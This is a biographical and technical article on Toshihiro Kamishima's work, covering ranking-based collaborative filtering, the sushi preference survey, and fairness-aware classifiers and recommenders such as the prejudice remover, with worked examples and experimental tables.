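# Toshihiro Kamishima: career and research on recommendation and fairness in machine learning

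## Career and early work on rankings and recommendation, 1994 to 2010

Toshihiro Kamishima (神嶌敏弘) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs learn rules from data. He spent thirty years in public research laboratories. He first studied rankings, people's preferences and recommender systems, which are programs that suggest items a person may like. From about 2010 he turned to ways of limiting the influence of features such as gender or race on automated decisions. This work includes the prejudice remover, a 2012 method that won a test-of-time award in 2022, and recommendation independence, the condition that a system's recommendations are statistically independent of a chosen feature.

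### Posts from 1994 to 2026

Kamishima worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) from 1994 to 2024, according to his slides for a talk in Seoul, *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning* (Kamishima, 2026). Neither the slides nor his entry in Japan's database of public research grants mentions a university or a degree.

AIST in its present form dates from 2001, but Kamishima evidently counts his earlier years at the Electrotechnical Laboratory as AIST years. In September 1995 Kamishima and Nitta (1995) published a technical report, *Learning from Examples for Clustering*, from the inference section of that laboratory, a government institution that AIST later absorbed. Its staff moved to AIST in April 2001. According to AIST's *経歴等の公表* (2020), which gives its directors' careers, one director joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory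 in 1987 and led an AIST research group from April 2001.

The best record for the period after that is the grant database KAKEN, which takes affiliations from grant projects and so starts with his first project, in 2002. According to KAKEN's *KAMISHIMA Toshihiro*, he was a researcher in AIST's division for brain and neural information (脳神経情報研究部門) from 2002 and a senior researcher there by 2009. He was then a senior researcher in the human life technology division from 2010 to 2014, in the human informatics division in 2015 and 2016, and in the wider department of information technology and human factors from 2017 to 2023. A few entries for 2013, 2014 and 2016 list him as "researcher", probably because project teams filled in their forms differently, not because he was demoted.

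He left AIST in 2024. KAKEN lists him that year as a part-time teacher at Yokohama National University's graduate school of engineering, and its Japanese-language record, *神嶌 敏弘*, gives the same post as current for fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026. He may have taken the post partly to finish a grant project, since his last one, on fairness and causal graphs, ran from fiscal 2021 to 2024 and is listed under both institutions. KAKEN's English-language record showed no current post in May 2026, and in July he introduced himself in Seoul as an "Independent Researcher". It is unclear whether the Yokohama post has formally ended. He has stayed active in the field, and the csauthors bibliography, *Toshihiro Kamishima*, lists the 2025 edition of a workshop on responsible recommendation among his publications.

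Kamishima led six of the twelve grant projects listed under his name in KAKEN. Their titles roughly reflect how his research subject changed, from collaborative filtering based on ranked preferences (2004 to 2005) to transfer learning for new recommender systems (2009 to 2011), and then to four consecutive projects on fairness or neutrality (2012 to 2024). He also helped supervise the 2014 Japanese edition of Hastie and colleagues' statistics textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, and he translated Pedro Domingos's popular book *The Master Algorithm* in 2021.

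### Akaho, Asoh and Sakuma

Kamishima had three frequent co-authors, of whom Shotaro Akaho, also of AIST, was by far the closest. KAKEN lists seven projects and 67 outputs that the two shared, far more than Kamishima shared with anyone else. Akaho's grants concerned information geometry, which treats families of probability distributions as curved spaces, and from 2010 to 2012 he led a project that applied it to recommendation with privacy protection. He worked with Kamishima on nearly everything, from learning orderings in 2002 to experiments on biased data in 2021.

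Hideki Asoh also worked at AIST, where KAKEN lists him as deputy director of the artificial intelligence research centre from 2015. He led a project on medical records from 2011 to 2013, in which Kamishima took part. Its results included models of how doctors treat diabetes. Asoh also co-wrote the fairness papers from 2012 onward. KAKEN lists one project and 19 outputs that he and Kamishima share.

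Jun Sakuma was at the University of Tsukuba when he led his grants on privacy and the security of machine learning. His count in KAKEN, two projects and four outputs, understates his work with Kamishima. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 43 publications by Kamishima. Sakuma co-wrote 11 of them, all from 2011 onwards and most about fairness or neutrality. Asoh co-wrote 10, and Akaho, who has the highest count in both sources, co-wrote 26.

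### Classifiers, sensitive features and independence

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases with known answers to assign a new case to a class, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. A recommender system predicts what a particular person will like and suggests the best candidates.

A sensitive feature, which Kamishima denotes by S, is one whose influence on the outcome somebody wants to limit. Gender and race are obvious examples, but Kamishima leaves the choice to the user or analyst and also gives the example of the brand of an item for sale.

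Two quantities are statistically independent when knowing one does not help predict the other. This means the probability of both together equals the product of their separate probabilities, Pr[Y, S] = Pr[Y] × Pr[S]. Suppose that 100 women and 200 men apply for a loan and the bank approves 30 of the women and 60 of the men. The approval rate is 30% overall and in each group, so learning an applicant's gender does not change the estimated chance of approval. Approved women make up 30 of the 300 applicants, or 0.1, which equals the overall approval rate times the proportion of applicants who are women (0.3 × 1/3). If the bank had approved 20 women and 70 men, the overall rate would still be 30%, but the rate would be 20% for women and 35% for men, so approval and gender would not be independent.

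### Learning from examples of groups and orderings

Kamishima's earliest traceable research was on clustering, which means dividing a set of objects into groups of similar ones, for example to split an image into regions. In 1995, Kamishima and Nitta wrote that users often fail to get the division they want. They proposed a program that learns from examples, each consisting of a set of objects and the division that a person considers right for it. From many such examples, the program learns a criterion that it can apply to a set it has never seen. They combined existing methods of learning from examples with numerical classification. In 2003, Kamishima followed this work with a journal article written with Fumio Motoyoshi, *Learning from Cluster Examples*.

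This work reflected a doubt about clustering itself. In *Absolute Clustering and Relative Clustering*, Kamishima (2006) pointed out that clustering is not a well-defined problem, because the usual description of a cluster (its members hold together and stand apart from the rest) resists any formal definition. If no formula determines which grouping is correct, a person's own examples are about the only standard left. Kamishima returned to the question of what a person can reliably tell a machine in the work on preferences.

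In 2002 he and Akaho extended the idea from groups to sequences in *Learning from Order Examples*. An order here is a list of objects sorted by some property such as preference, size or cost. In 2003 he and Jun Fujiki published a method for clustering such lists, which puts people with similar orderings in the same group. The method became part of his recommender system.

### Ranking instead of scoring

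That system goes back to a paper at KDD, a leading data mining conference, in August 2003. In *Nantonac Collaborative Filtering*, Kamishima (2003) proposed basing recommendations on orderings. Collaborative filtering automates word-of-mouth recommendation. Kamishima (2004) describes how it works in *「なんとなく協調フィルタリング」手法の開発*, a one-page article for AIST's magazine. The system starts with a database of many people's likes and dislikes. A new user states a taste for a few items, and the system finds people in the database with similar tastes and recommends items they like. Unlike content-based filtering, this method needs no description of the items.

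Recommender systems need a way to measure how much a person likes something. Most used a scale running from "dislike" to "like" in equal steps, typically 1 to 5, an approach psychologists call the semantic differential method. In *Nantonac Collaborative Filtering*, a follow-up to the 2003 paper with the same main title, Kamishima (2005) set out the assumptions needed to treat such scores as measurements. The steps on any one person's scale must be equal in size, and everyone's scale must have the same total length. He thought scores that meet these conditions were generally hard to obtain, and added that psychological factors distort scores further.

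In an invented example, Yuki rates tuna 5, squid 4 and egg 1, while Ken rates tuna 4, squid 2 and egg 1. There is no reason to believe that Yuki likes squid exactly as much as Ken likes tuna, even though both scores are 4. The standard correction, subtracting each person's average, does not help much here. Squid is above Yuki's average of 3.33 but below Ken's average of 2.33, so a program would treat Yuki as rather liking squid and Ken as rather disliking it. Yet if asked to sort the three, both would give the same order of tuna, squid and egg. Their scores may differ only because each person uses the numbers differently.

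Perhaps Ken really is unenthusiastic about squid, in which case the ranking has discarded accurate information. Ranking helps only if the sizes of the gaps between scores contain more noise than information, and only data can show whether they do.

Kamishima proposed that users sort a handful of items from most to least liked, a procedure known as the ranking method. He named the approach "nantonac" collaborative filtering, from the Japanese *nantonaku*, roughly "somehow" or "without quite knowing why", because sorting lets people express their preferences more intuitively.

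### How the method computes a recommendation

The basic version takes GroupLens, a well-known recommender for online news from 1994, and puts ranks where GroupLens had scores. To compare two people it uses Spearman's rank correlation. For two orderings of the same n items, let d be the sum of the squared differences in rank. Then

ρ = 1 − 6d / (n³ − n).

Yuki and Ken have identical orderings, so d = 0 and ρ = 1. For someone who sorts the three items the opposite way round, the differences are 2, 0 and 2, which gives d = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. (On the raw scores, ordinary correlation between Yuki and Ken comes to about 0.89.)

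To predict how the current user would rank item j, the system collects everyone in the database who ranked j. For each such person i it takes the rank of j minus that person's average rank over the items that both people have sorted, and weights the result by the correlation with the current user:

predicted position of j = Σ ρᵢ × (rankᵢ(j) − averageᵢ) / Σ |ρᵢ|.

Lower numbers are better because rank 1 is the favourite. If one person with ρ = 0.8 placed eel two positions better than average, and another with ρ = −0.5 placed it three positions worse, the sum is 0.8 × (−2) + (−0.5) × 3 = −3.1, and dividing by 1.3 gives about −2.4. Both people count in favour of eel, the second because that person's tastes tend to be opposite to the user's. The system sorts all candidates by this number and recommends those with the lowest values.

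Spearman's formula works only if both people sorted the same items, and usually they did not. Kamishima and Akaho had published a way of filling in the missing items in 2004, and the 2005 version uses it. It relies on a central order, which is a kind of average of many people's lists. Finding the exact central order is in general intractable (NP-hard), so Kamishima had been approximating it with a statistical model due to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The computing time for that grew with the square of the length of the list, and in 2005 he replaced it with a much quicker method. If someone ranks an item second out of ten, and the full range holds 100 items, then its expected rank in the full list is 2 × 101/11, or about 18, provided the ten were a random draw. The method averages these expected ranks over everyone who ranked the item and adds one imaginary vote for the exact middle,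 50.5, to limit how far one person's ranking can raise an item. An item placed second of ten by only one person therefore gets about 34, while one placed there by nine people gets about 22.

### The sushi survey

To test all this, Kamishima needed both scores and rankings from the same people, so he surveyed them about sushi. PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014), an entry in a public library of preference data, describes responses from 5,000 people, who all ranked the same ten kinds of sushi in full. The data also include rankings and scores from 0 to 4 for items from a larger set of 100 kinds. Kamishima explains that each person ranked only ten items from the larger set. The survey also recorded gender, age and region.

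Using these data, Kamishima found in 2004 that rankings gave more accurate predictions than scores once a user had supplied five or more items. This threshold makes sense because very short rankings contain few pairwise comparisons. Three items give only three, while five give ten and ten give 45. The result is good evidence that rankings can improve predictions, but it comes from one kind of food, which most Japanese respondents know well. People might find it harder to rank films or books, many of which they have never seen or read.

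Another weakness of the ranking method is that people can sort only about ten items at a time, so a single list limits what the system can learn about each person. In the 2005 paper, people in the database therefore each contributed several short lists, while the current user still gave just one. Kamishima tried two ways of using the extra lists in the correlation method. One pools all the lists and ignores who wrote them, and the other first merges each person's lists into a single central order.

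For the experiment, he hid people's rankings of the common ten kinds and predicted them from their rankings of the other ten, using databases of 100 to 5,000 people. Two lists of five per person worked almost as well as one full list of ten. Pooling and merging were about equally accurate, but merging is faster in use because much of the work can be done in advance. He also tried grouping people into clusters beforehand, which is faster still because a new user's list is compared with a few central orders instead of thousands of individual ones. In his experiments up to then, however, clustering had been less accurate than the correlation method.

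The 2005 result is somewhat better than could be expected in practice, because Kamishima drew both lists of five from a single list of ten that each person had already given, rather than asking for them separately. The two lists therefore could not contradict each other. People who sort five items today and five tomorrow will sometimes put the same pair in opposite orders, and the experiment does not measure how much this worsens the results.

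The data have stayed in use longer than the method they were meant to test. PrefLib describes them in election terms ("5000 Voters, 10 Alternatives"), and the statistics package BayesMallows includes the ten-item rankings as an example, documented on its page *Sushi rankings*. PrefLib's own copy contained a conversion error until January 2016, which may affect older studies that used it. PrefLib now sends users to Kamishima's website for the files.

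### Object ranking and transfer learning

Nantonac filtering can rank an item only if somebody in the database has already ranked it. Over the same years, Kamishima worked on the more general task of learning from example orderings how to sort items that nobody has ranked. He first called this task supervised ordering and later object ranking, and dblp lists both *Dimension Reduction for Supervised Ordering* (2006) and a companion, *Dimension Reduction for Object Ranking* (2010).

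Kamishima and Akaho presented their own approach in a 2006 journal article, *Supervised ordering by regression combined with Thurstone's model*. Thurstone's model, from 1927, assumes that each item has a position on a hidden scale and that every judgement adds some random error to it. If nine people in ten prefer tuna to egg, the two are probably farther apart on the scale than if the split is nearly even. The model thus converts orderings into numbers. Regression, the standard technique for predicting a number from known features, can then learn how an item's position depends on, say, price or oiliness, and can place a new kind of sushi on the scale from its features alone.

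Other researchers had competing methods for object ranking, and Kamishima published several comparisons of them with Hideto Kazawa and Akaho. The first appeared in 2004, followed by an empirical survey in 2005 and a longer chapter, *A Survey and Empirical Comparison of Object Ranking Methods*, in the 2010 volume *Preference Learning*. He also gave an invited talk on object ranking at a European workshop in Bled, Slovenia, in September 2009.

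Late in this period, Kamishima worked on learning from scarce data. A new recommender system, for example, has few users and so hardly any recorded preferences to learn from. Transfer learning tries to compensate by using data from a related but different task. In 2008 Kamishima, Masahiro Hamasaki and Akaho gave talks on a method they called BaggTaming, subtitled "Learning from Wild and Tame Data". They applied it to Hatena Bookmark, a Japanese service on which people save web pages and label them with their own tags. Each person supplies only a few tags, and the plentiful tags from other people are an imperfect substitute because everyone uses tags somewhat differently. The method became TrBagg, for transfer and bagging, in the resulting 2009 paper, where the task was again to predict which tags a particular user would choose. Bagging is an older technique that trains many classifiers on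 random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Kamishima's grant from 2009 to 2011 was for applying transfer learning to the start-up problem of recommender systems, and in 2010 he wrote a survey of transfer learning for the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

That September he and Akaho presented a new, model-based version of nantonac filtering in Barcelona. His interests had already begun to shift. In October 2009 he spoke on recommender systems and privacy at a meeting about official statistics, and in June 2010 he, Akaho and Sakuma presented a recommender system that sets a custom price for each customer.

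## The turn to fairness and the prejudice remover, 2010 to 2018

In June 2010, Kamishima presented a pricing system that deliberately treated customers differently by deciding for each one whether to offer a discount. *Customized Pricing Recommender System* (Kamishima, Akaho and Sakuma, 2010) described the system and discussed its benefits for buyers and sellers. His first work on fairness, *Fairness-Aware Learning* (Kamishima and Akaho, 2011), addressed how to stop a program from treating people differently. It was presented at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's meeting in June 2011.

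Kamishima's work on fairness grew out of his research on recommender systems. The 2011 paper came out of his grant for that research and was partly motivated by a problem with customer data. A shop may collect personal information under a contract that allows its use only for recommendations. But recommendations affect what people buy, so the purchase records indirectly reflect that information, and using them for another purpose may need care.

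In December 2011, Kamishima, Akaho and Sakuma presented the work at a workshop on privacy in data mining in Vancouver. The best-known version, *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012), set out the method in full at ECML PKDD, Europe's main machine learning and data mining conference. By then Kamishima had a grant specifically for fairness research. KAKEN lists the grant, *Data Mining Techniequs that aware social fairness*, as running from April 2012 to March 2015 with a budget of 5.33 million yen.

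### Earlier work and a new name

Two groups had begun working on fairness before Kamishima. One was Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, who in 2008 looked for discrimination in association rules, which are patterns such as "applicants from this district are usually refused". They called a rule unfair if adding a sensitive condition made the bad outcome more likely by more than a chosen factor α. If a bank refuses 20% of applicants from a district but 50% of the women from there, the factor is 2.5, so the rule is unfair when α is 2.

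Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer moved from detecting discrimination to preventing it. In 2010 they published three ways to modify naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as separate evidence for a class, so that its decisions no longer depended on gender.

This earlier work used the term "discrimination-aware". Kamishima wrote "fairness-aware" instead because the methods have uses besides preventing discrimination, such as honouring a contract about data, and because "discrimination" was confusing in machine learning, where it often just means classification.

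### Three causes of unfairness

Calders and Verwer had tested their methods on US census records, known as the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women do. Calders and Verwer measured unfairness by subtracting one rate from the other, which gives a gap of 0.19 in the data. An ordinary naive Bayes classifier widened the gap to 0.34. When they deleted gender from the training data, it was still 0.28.

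Two things are going on here, and Kamishima and colleagues gave them separate names. They proposed three causes of unfairness in all.

Kamishima and his colleagues define prejudice as statistical dependence between the sensitive feature and either the outcome or the other features. Prejudice is direct if the model uses the sensitive feature itself, and deleting that feature removes it. It is indirect if the outcome still depends on the sensitive feature through other features. For example, a lender may ignore race but use addresses, which give much of the same information if people of one race live mostly in one area. Calders and Verwer called this the red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing red lines on maps around minority neighbourhoods. Prejudice is latent if the other features are related to the sensitive one but the outcome is not. This does no harm to the decision, though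 it might break a rule against using the sensitive information at all.

Underestimation comes from having too little data. High-earning women are rare in the census file, and learning algorithms tend to drop rare patterns in favour of general ones, so the classifier can be more unfair than the records it learned from. The problem would disappear with unlimited data, but Kamishima and Akaho observed that this does not help someone who gets a worse decision in the meantime. They measured underestimation by the distance between the outcomes in the data and those the model produces.

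Negative legacy means that the training data are unfair. A bank that refused members of a minority without assessing them has few records of whether people in that group repay loans, and a bank that wrongly rejected good applicants has labelled them incorrectly in its data. Either fault can seldom be detected from the records alone. Kamishima suggested that a small set of fairly labelled cases could help correct the rest through transfer learning, which he had been working on until then.

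Kamishima chose to work on indirect prejudice. He reasoned that few laws require removing latent prejudice and that negative legacy is hard to repair without extra information.

### How the prejudice remover works

The method builds on logistic regression, a standard classifier. This multiplies each of a person's features by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a person with features x and sensitive feature s, the model is

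Pr[Y = 1 | x, s] = σ(x · wₛ).

The subscript on w means that men and women have separate sets of weights. The program therefore needs each applicant's gender as input during both training and use.

Training normally looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. If L is the logarithm of that probability, the prejudice remover minimizes

−L + ηR + (λ/2) Σₛ ‖wₛ‖².

The last term is standard and keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit noise in the data. R is the penalty for prejudice, and η sets its strength. At η = 0 the penalty has no effect, and a larger η increases independence at the expense of accuracy.

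For R, Kamishima chose the mutual information between the prediction Y and the sensitive feature S:

I(Y; S) = Σ Pr[y, s] × ln( Pr[y, s] / (Pr[y] × Pr[s]) ),

where the sum covers every combination of outcome and group. Suppose that two groups of 50 people apply for loans, and the bank approves 30 from one and 15 from the other. The overall approval rate is 0.45. Approved members of the first group make up 0.30 of all applicants, but independence would make it 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, so this combination contributes 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.225), or about 0.086. The other three contribute −0.064, −0.061 and 0.084. The total is about 0.046 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the bank had approved the same number from each group, the total would be zero.

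Since 0.046 is hard to interpret on its own, Kamishima also defined a normalized prejudice index. It divides the mutual information by √(H(Y) × H(S)), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The index ranges from 0 when Y and S are independent to 1 when each fully determines the other. It is about 0.067 in the loan example.

To use mutual information in training, the program has to compute it from the model's probabilities. The penalty becomes a sum over the people i in the training data and the two possible outcomes y:

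R = Σᵢ Σ_y Pr[y | xᵢ, sᵢ] × ln( Pr[y | sᵢ] / Pr[y] ).

This is the mutual information multiplied by the number of people, so in the loan example R would be about 4.6. Pr[y | s], the chance of approval for a group as a whole, is difficult to compute exactly because it would require averaging over every possible combination of features. Kamishima and colleagues instead averaged the model's probabilities for the group's members in the training data.

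In 2011 Kamishima and Akaho had used a quicker approximation of a group's average probability, the model's probability for an imaginary person with the group's average features. This can be far off because σ is curved. For example, two people with totals of 0 and 4 have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, but a person with the average total of 2 has a probability of 0.88. The results were erratic. The gap between men and women was 0.188 with no penalty, fell to 0.110 with η = 1, and rose to 0.444 with η = 2.

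The 2011 paper also contained a second penalty, the "unfairness hater", which the 2012 paper leaves out. It rewarded the model for differing from the most unfair classifier possible, which was trained beforehand and used only the sensitive feature. The measure of difference had no upper limit, so once η exceeded 1 this reward outweighed the other terms and the model put everyone in the same class.

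### The 2012 experiment

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 of the census records, with gender as the sensitive feature and 13 other features. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They compared the method mainly with two-naive-Bayes, the best of Calders and Verwer's three methods. Two-naive-Bayes trains one naive Bayes model for men and one for women, then adjusts the models' base rates in small steps until the gap in predicted classes is close to zero.

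| Method | Accuracy | Normalized prejudice index | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.0521 | 0.189 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 0.850 | 0.0491 | 0.184 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.0424 | 0.143 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.0238 | 0.050 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.0168 | 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes without gender | 0.826 | 0.0717 | 0.267 |
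| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.813 | 0.0000036 | −0.002 |

The penalty reduced prejudice, as intended, but it also made the predictions much less accurate. Only about 24% of the people in the data have high incomes, so a program that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time. At η = 30 the prejudice remover was hardly more accurate than that. Two-naive-Bayes was more accurate than the prejudice remover at η = 15 and came far closer to independence. Kamishima and colleagues conceded that their method was less efficient at removing prejudice.

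The table also supports the claim that deleting gender is not enough, since doing so lowered the gap only from 0.189 to 0.184. The 2011 paper, however, had reported a gap of −0.031 for the same baseline, logistic regression without gender, and concluded that it showed almost no red-lining. The 2012 paper does not explain the change. The 0.184 figure is probably correct, because Kamishima's team obtained a similar gap, 0.172, on a slightly different version of the data in 2017.

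Kamishima and colleagues defended the prejudice remover by arguing that it could rely less on features related to gender and more on unrelated features that predict whether someone will repay a loan. Two-naive-Bayes, by contrast, in effect raises the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group alike, including people who are unlikely to repay.

To show this, they made 20,000 artificial records with two features. The first was a random number unrelated to the sensitive feature. The second was the same number plus 1 for one group and minus 1 for the other. Without the penalty, both features had weights of about 11. At η = 150, the weights in one group were 55.3 and −53.0. They took the slightly smaller size of the second weight as a sign that the penalty was pushing the program to ignore the feature related to the group.

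The weights do not support this, because a feature with a weight of −53 is not being ignored. The two features nearly cancel, and the constant terms cancel the shift between the groups, so both groups end up with almost the same cut-off on the underlying random number. That result is fair by the paper's definition. But within each group the two features carry identical information, so the test could not show whether the method relies more on the unrelated one, though the argument about repayment may still be right.

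### Equal averages, unequal decisions

At a workshop in 2013, Kamishima and his co-authors took up the question of why an older and simpler method came so much closer to independence. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017), a journal article printed in 2018, gave the full answer. The prejudice remover makes the model's probabilities independent of the sensitive feature, but people receive decisions, which the program makes by comparing each probability with a threshold, usually 0.5.

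Suppose everyone in group A has a probability of 0.6, while half of group B has 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the mutual information that the penalty measures is zero. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of A and only half of B. If the groups are equal in size, the mutual information between the decisions and the groups is about 0.22 nats, nearly five times that in the loan example.

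The prejudice remover aims at a condition that Kamishima called model-based independence. This condition would be the right one if the program made its decisions at random, so that a person with a probability of 0.6 was accepted six times in ten. Actual independence is the same condition applied to the decisions made after the threshold. In a small artificial model where the class was independent of the group by construction, he varied the share of favourable outcomes from 0 to 1 and found that the decisions were independent of the group at only three points.

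He called the second source of error model bias. Any type of model can represent only some patterns, so the world it describes differs from the real one, and independence in the model does not guarantee independence in reality. This matters for naive Bayes, which also models how the features are distributed. The prejudice remover largely avoids this bias by averaging over real people in the training data, so its error comes mainly from the threshold. Two-naive-Bayes avoids both errors because it keeps adjusting until the gap in its actual decisions closes.

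### The corrected classifiers

The obvious fix was to compute the penalty from decisions instead of probabilities. This makes training harder because a tiny change in a weight usually changes no decision and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Kamishima had to replace the usual gradient method with a slower search that doesn't use gradients.

He and his colleagues also generalized a 2012 method by Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang that gives each group its own threshold. They made a naive Bayes version for each kind of independence, and then one that works with any classifier that produces a score. This last version trains a separate scoring function for each group and adds a constant to each so that both groups have the same rate of favourable decisions. It tries many rates and keeps the one that fits the data best.

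They ran the tests on 15,696 records from the Adult data and on 60,420 from a Dutch census, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high-income profession. Gender was again the sensitive feature.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Dutch: accuracy | Dutch: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without gender | 0.862 | 0.172 | 0.819 | 0.171 |
| Prejudice remover, original | 0.814 | 0.056 | 0.790 | 0.161 |
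| Prejudice remover, corrected | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.716 | 0.001 |
| Naive Bayes without gender | 0.820 | 0.348 | 0.787 | 0.159 |
| Naive Bayes, model-based independence | 0.820 | 0.160 | 0.808 | 0.346 |
| Naive Bayes, actual independence | 0.837 | 0.002 | 0.765 | −0.002 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.825 | 0.000 | 0.757 | −0.003 |
| Logistic regression with group thresholds | 0.840 | 0.000 | 0.778 | −0.001 |

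The naive Bayes rows are the best evidence for the diagnosis. On the Dutch data, the gap was 0.159 when gender was left out, 0.346 with model-based independence, and close to zero with actual independence. The two versions of the prejudice remover are harder to compare because they used very different penalty weights, 30 for the original and 10,000 for the corrected one. The original's weight could not go much higher because above 100 it put everyone in one class.

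Even at η = 30, the prejudice remover predicted a high income for only 5% of people in the Adult data, when the true share was 23.5%. Treating two groups alike is easier if almost nobody in either gets the favourable result. Predicting too few favourable results may also have caused the low accuracy at η = 30 in the 2012 experiment.

The correction worked, but the prejudice remover was still not the best choice. On the Dutch data its accuracy fell to 0.716, about an eighth below ordinary logistic regression's, and it gave the favourable prediction to 63.5% of people when the true share was 47.6%. Logistic regression with a separate threshold for each group was more accurate on both datasets, and its gaps between groups were at least as small. Kamishima's own results therefore favour adjusting a finished classifier over building the penalty into its training, at least when the aim is equal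 rates for two groups.

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the recorded labels, but Kamishima and colleagues acknowledged that requiring independence implies those labels may be unfair or unreliable. They therefore created artificial data in which each person had a fair label, unrelated to the sensitive feature, and an unfair one, and trained the classifiers only on the unfair labels. Ordinary logistic regression matched 98.4% of the unfair labels and 89.4% of the fair ones. Two-naive-Bayes matched the most fair labels, at 93.2%. The original prejudice remover matched 92.0% of them and the corrected version only 90.6%, although the corrected version's decisions were closer to independence.

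A fairness method can recover better labels than the ones it learned from, provided that the fair labels are unrelated to the sensitive feature. The authors constructed their data to meet this condition. In real records nobody can observe the fair labels, and whether to assume they are independent of that feature depends on a judgement about how the records were produced.

### Awards and software

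The 2012 paper became a standard reference in the field. In the preface to the ECML PKDD 2022 proceedings, *Machine Learning and Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, Amini, Canu and colleagues (2023) list it as the winner of the Test of Time Award for the "highest impact paper" of the 2012 conference. Calders and Verwer had already won a Test of Time Award for their competing naive Bayes paper, which the awards chairs called "ahead of the current trend", according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

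The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 and the Holistic AI library both include the prejudice remover. The AIF360 version runs a modified copy of the code from the 2012 paper, so it presumably still aims at model-based independence and has the weakness that Kamishima later diagnosed. It sets η to 1 by default. In the 2012 experiment, even η = 5 reduced the gap only from 0.189 to 0.143, so a user who keeps the default may see little effect.

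## Recommendations independent of a chosen feature, 2012 to 2025

In 2012 Kamishima also applied his fairness method to recommender systems, the subject from which it had developed. In *Information Neutral Recommender System*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) proposed a recommender whose predictions do not depend on one chosen feature, such as a film's age or the user's gender. They called this property neutrality, and by 2016 Kamishima was calling the same condition recommendation independence.

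### The filter bubble

The original motive was a worry that personalized services enclose people in a "filter bubble" without telling them, as the campaigner Eli Pariser argued in a 2011 book. In one of his examples, Facebook at first suggested both conservatives and progressives as friends. He mostly chose progressives, and the conservatives gradually disappeared from the suggestions.

A panel debated the idea that year at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. The panelists pointed out that recommending one thing always means leaving out another, so complete neutrality is impossible. They suggested, among other things, a tool that lets people look at things from other viewpoints, and Kamishima set out to build one.

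Kamishima supported the point about impossibility with the ugly duckling theorem, from a 1969 book by Satosi Watanabe. Suppose ducklings differ in two yes-or-no features, which makes four possible kinds. There are 16 ways to divide the four kinds into two classes, and any two kinds end up in the same class in exactly eight of them. The ugly duckling is therefore no more different from the others than they are from each other, unless someone gives a feature such as black feathers more weight. A recommender also has to give some features more weight to separate interesting items from uninteresting ones, but it can still ignore one particular feature.

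Formally, the predicted rating must be statistically independent of the sensitive feature. This differs from diversity, which requires the items in a list to be unlike one another. A neutral system may suggest ten very similar people as friends, as long as their politics did not affect the suggestions.

However, meeting this condition does not necessarily remove users' filter bubbles. Suppose half of a site's users are progressive and half conservative, and the system predicts a rating of 5 for possible friends who share a user's politics and 1 for the others. Across all users, progressive and conservative candidates each get a 5 half the time and a 1 half the time. The predictions are exactly independent of the candidate's politics, yet every user sees only like-minded people. The condition is better suited to helping a shopping site treat its suppliers fairly, a use that Kamishima, Akaho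 and colleagues (2013) also proposed in *Efficiency Improvement of Neutrality-Enhanced Recommendation*.

### The rating model and its penalties

The system builds on matrix factorization, a common method of collaborative filtering. It predicts user x's rating of film y as

r̂(x, y) = μ + bₓ + c_y + pₓ · q_y.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, bₓ is how generously the user rates, and c_y is how much people like the film. The last term compares a short list of numbers describing the user's tastes with a matching list for the film. If the four terms are 3.6, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, the predicted rating is 4.0.

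Kamishima gave the model two complete sets of these numbers, one for each value of the sensitive feature, and added the mutual information penalty from his work on classifiers. Training minimizes

Σ (r − r̂)² + η I(R̂; S) + λ reg,

where r is the real rating, and η and the last term work as they do in the prejudice remover.

To estimate the mutual information, the 2012 program counted how many predictions fell into each of five bins, centred on the ratings 1 to 5. It therefore needed a slow search without gradients, like the later, corrected prejudice remover. Kamishima and colleagues could test it on only 9,409 of the 100,000 film ratings in a public MovieLens dataset. As they raised η from 0 to 50, the predictions depended less on whether a film was released after 1990 and on the user's gender, with little increase in error. They chose the film's age because older films tend to get higher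 ratings, perhaps because people keep watching only the good ones.

In 2013 they introduced two much faster penalties. Mean matching penalizes the squared difference between the average predictions for the two groups. Rating matching penalizes any difference between the predictions that the two sets of parameters give for each user and film in the training data. Both took minutes on the full 100,000 ratings, which the mutual information penalties had failed to process in several days.

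On the small dataset, the ordinary model's predictions were off by 0.759 points on average, compared with 0.903 for predicting 3.74 every time. With every penalty, the error stayed below 0.903. Mean matching narrowed the gap between old and new films, which was 0.36 points at the lowest η, but it did little for gender, where the gap was only 0.024 to begin with. Rating matching worked for gender but failed on the films' age.

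Kamishima and colleagues suspected that rating matching was too strict for the film data. A simpler explanation is that rating matching makes the two sets of parameters agree, which turns the model back into the ordinary one. That model has a term for how well people like each film, so it still gives old classics high ratings. This would also explain why errors sometimes fell as η rose, since the merged model learns from both groups' data.

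### Popularity bias

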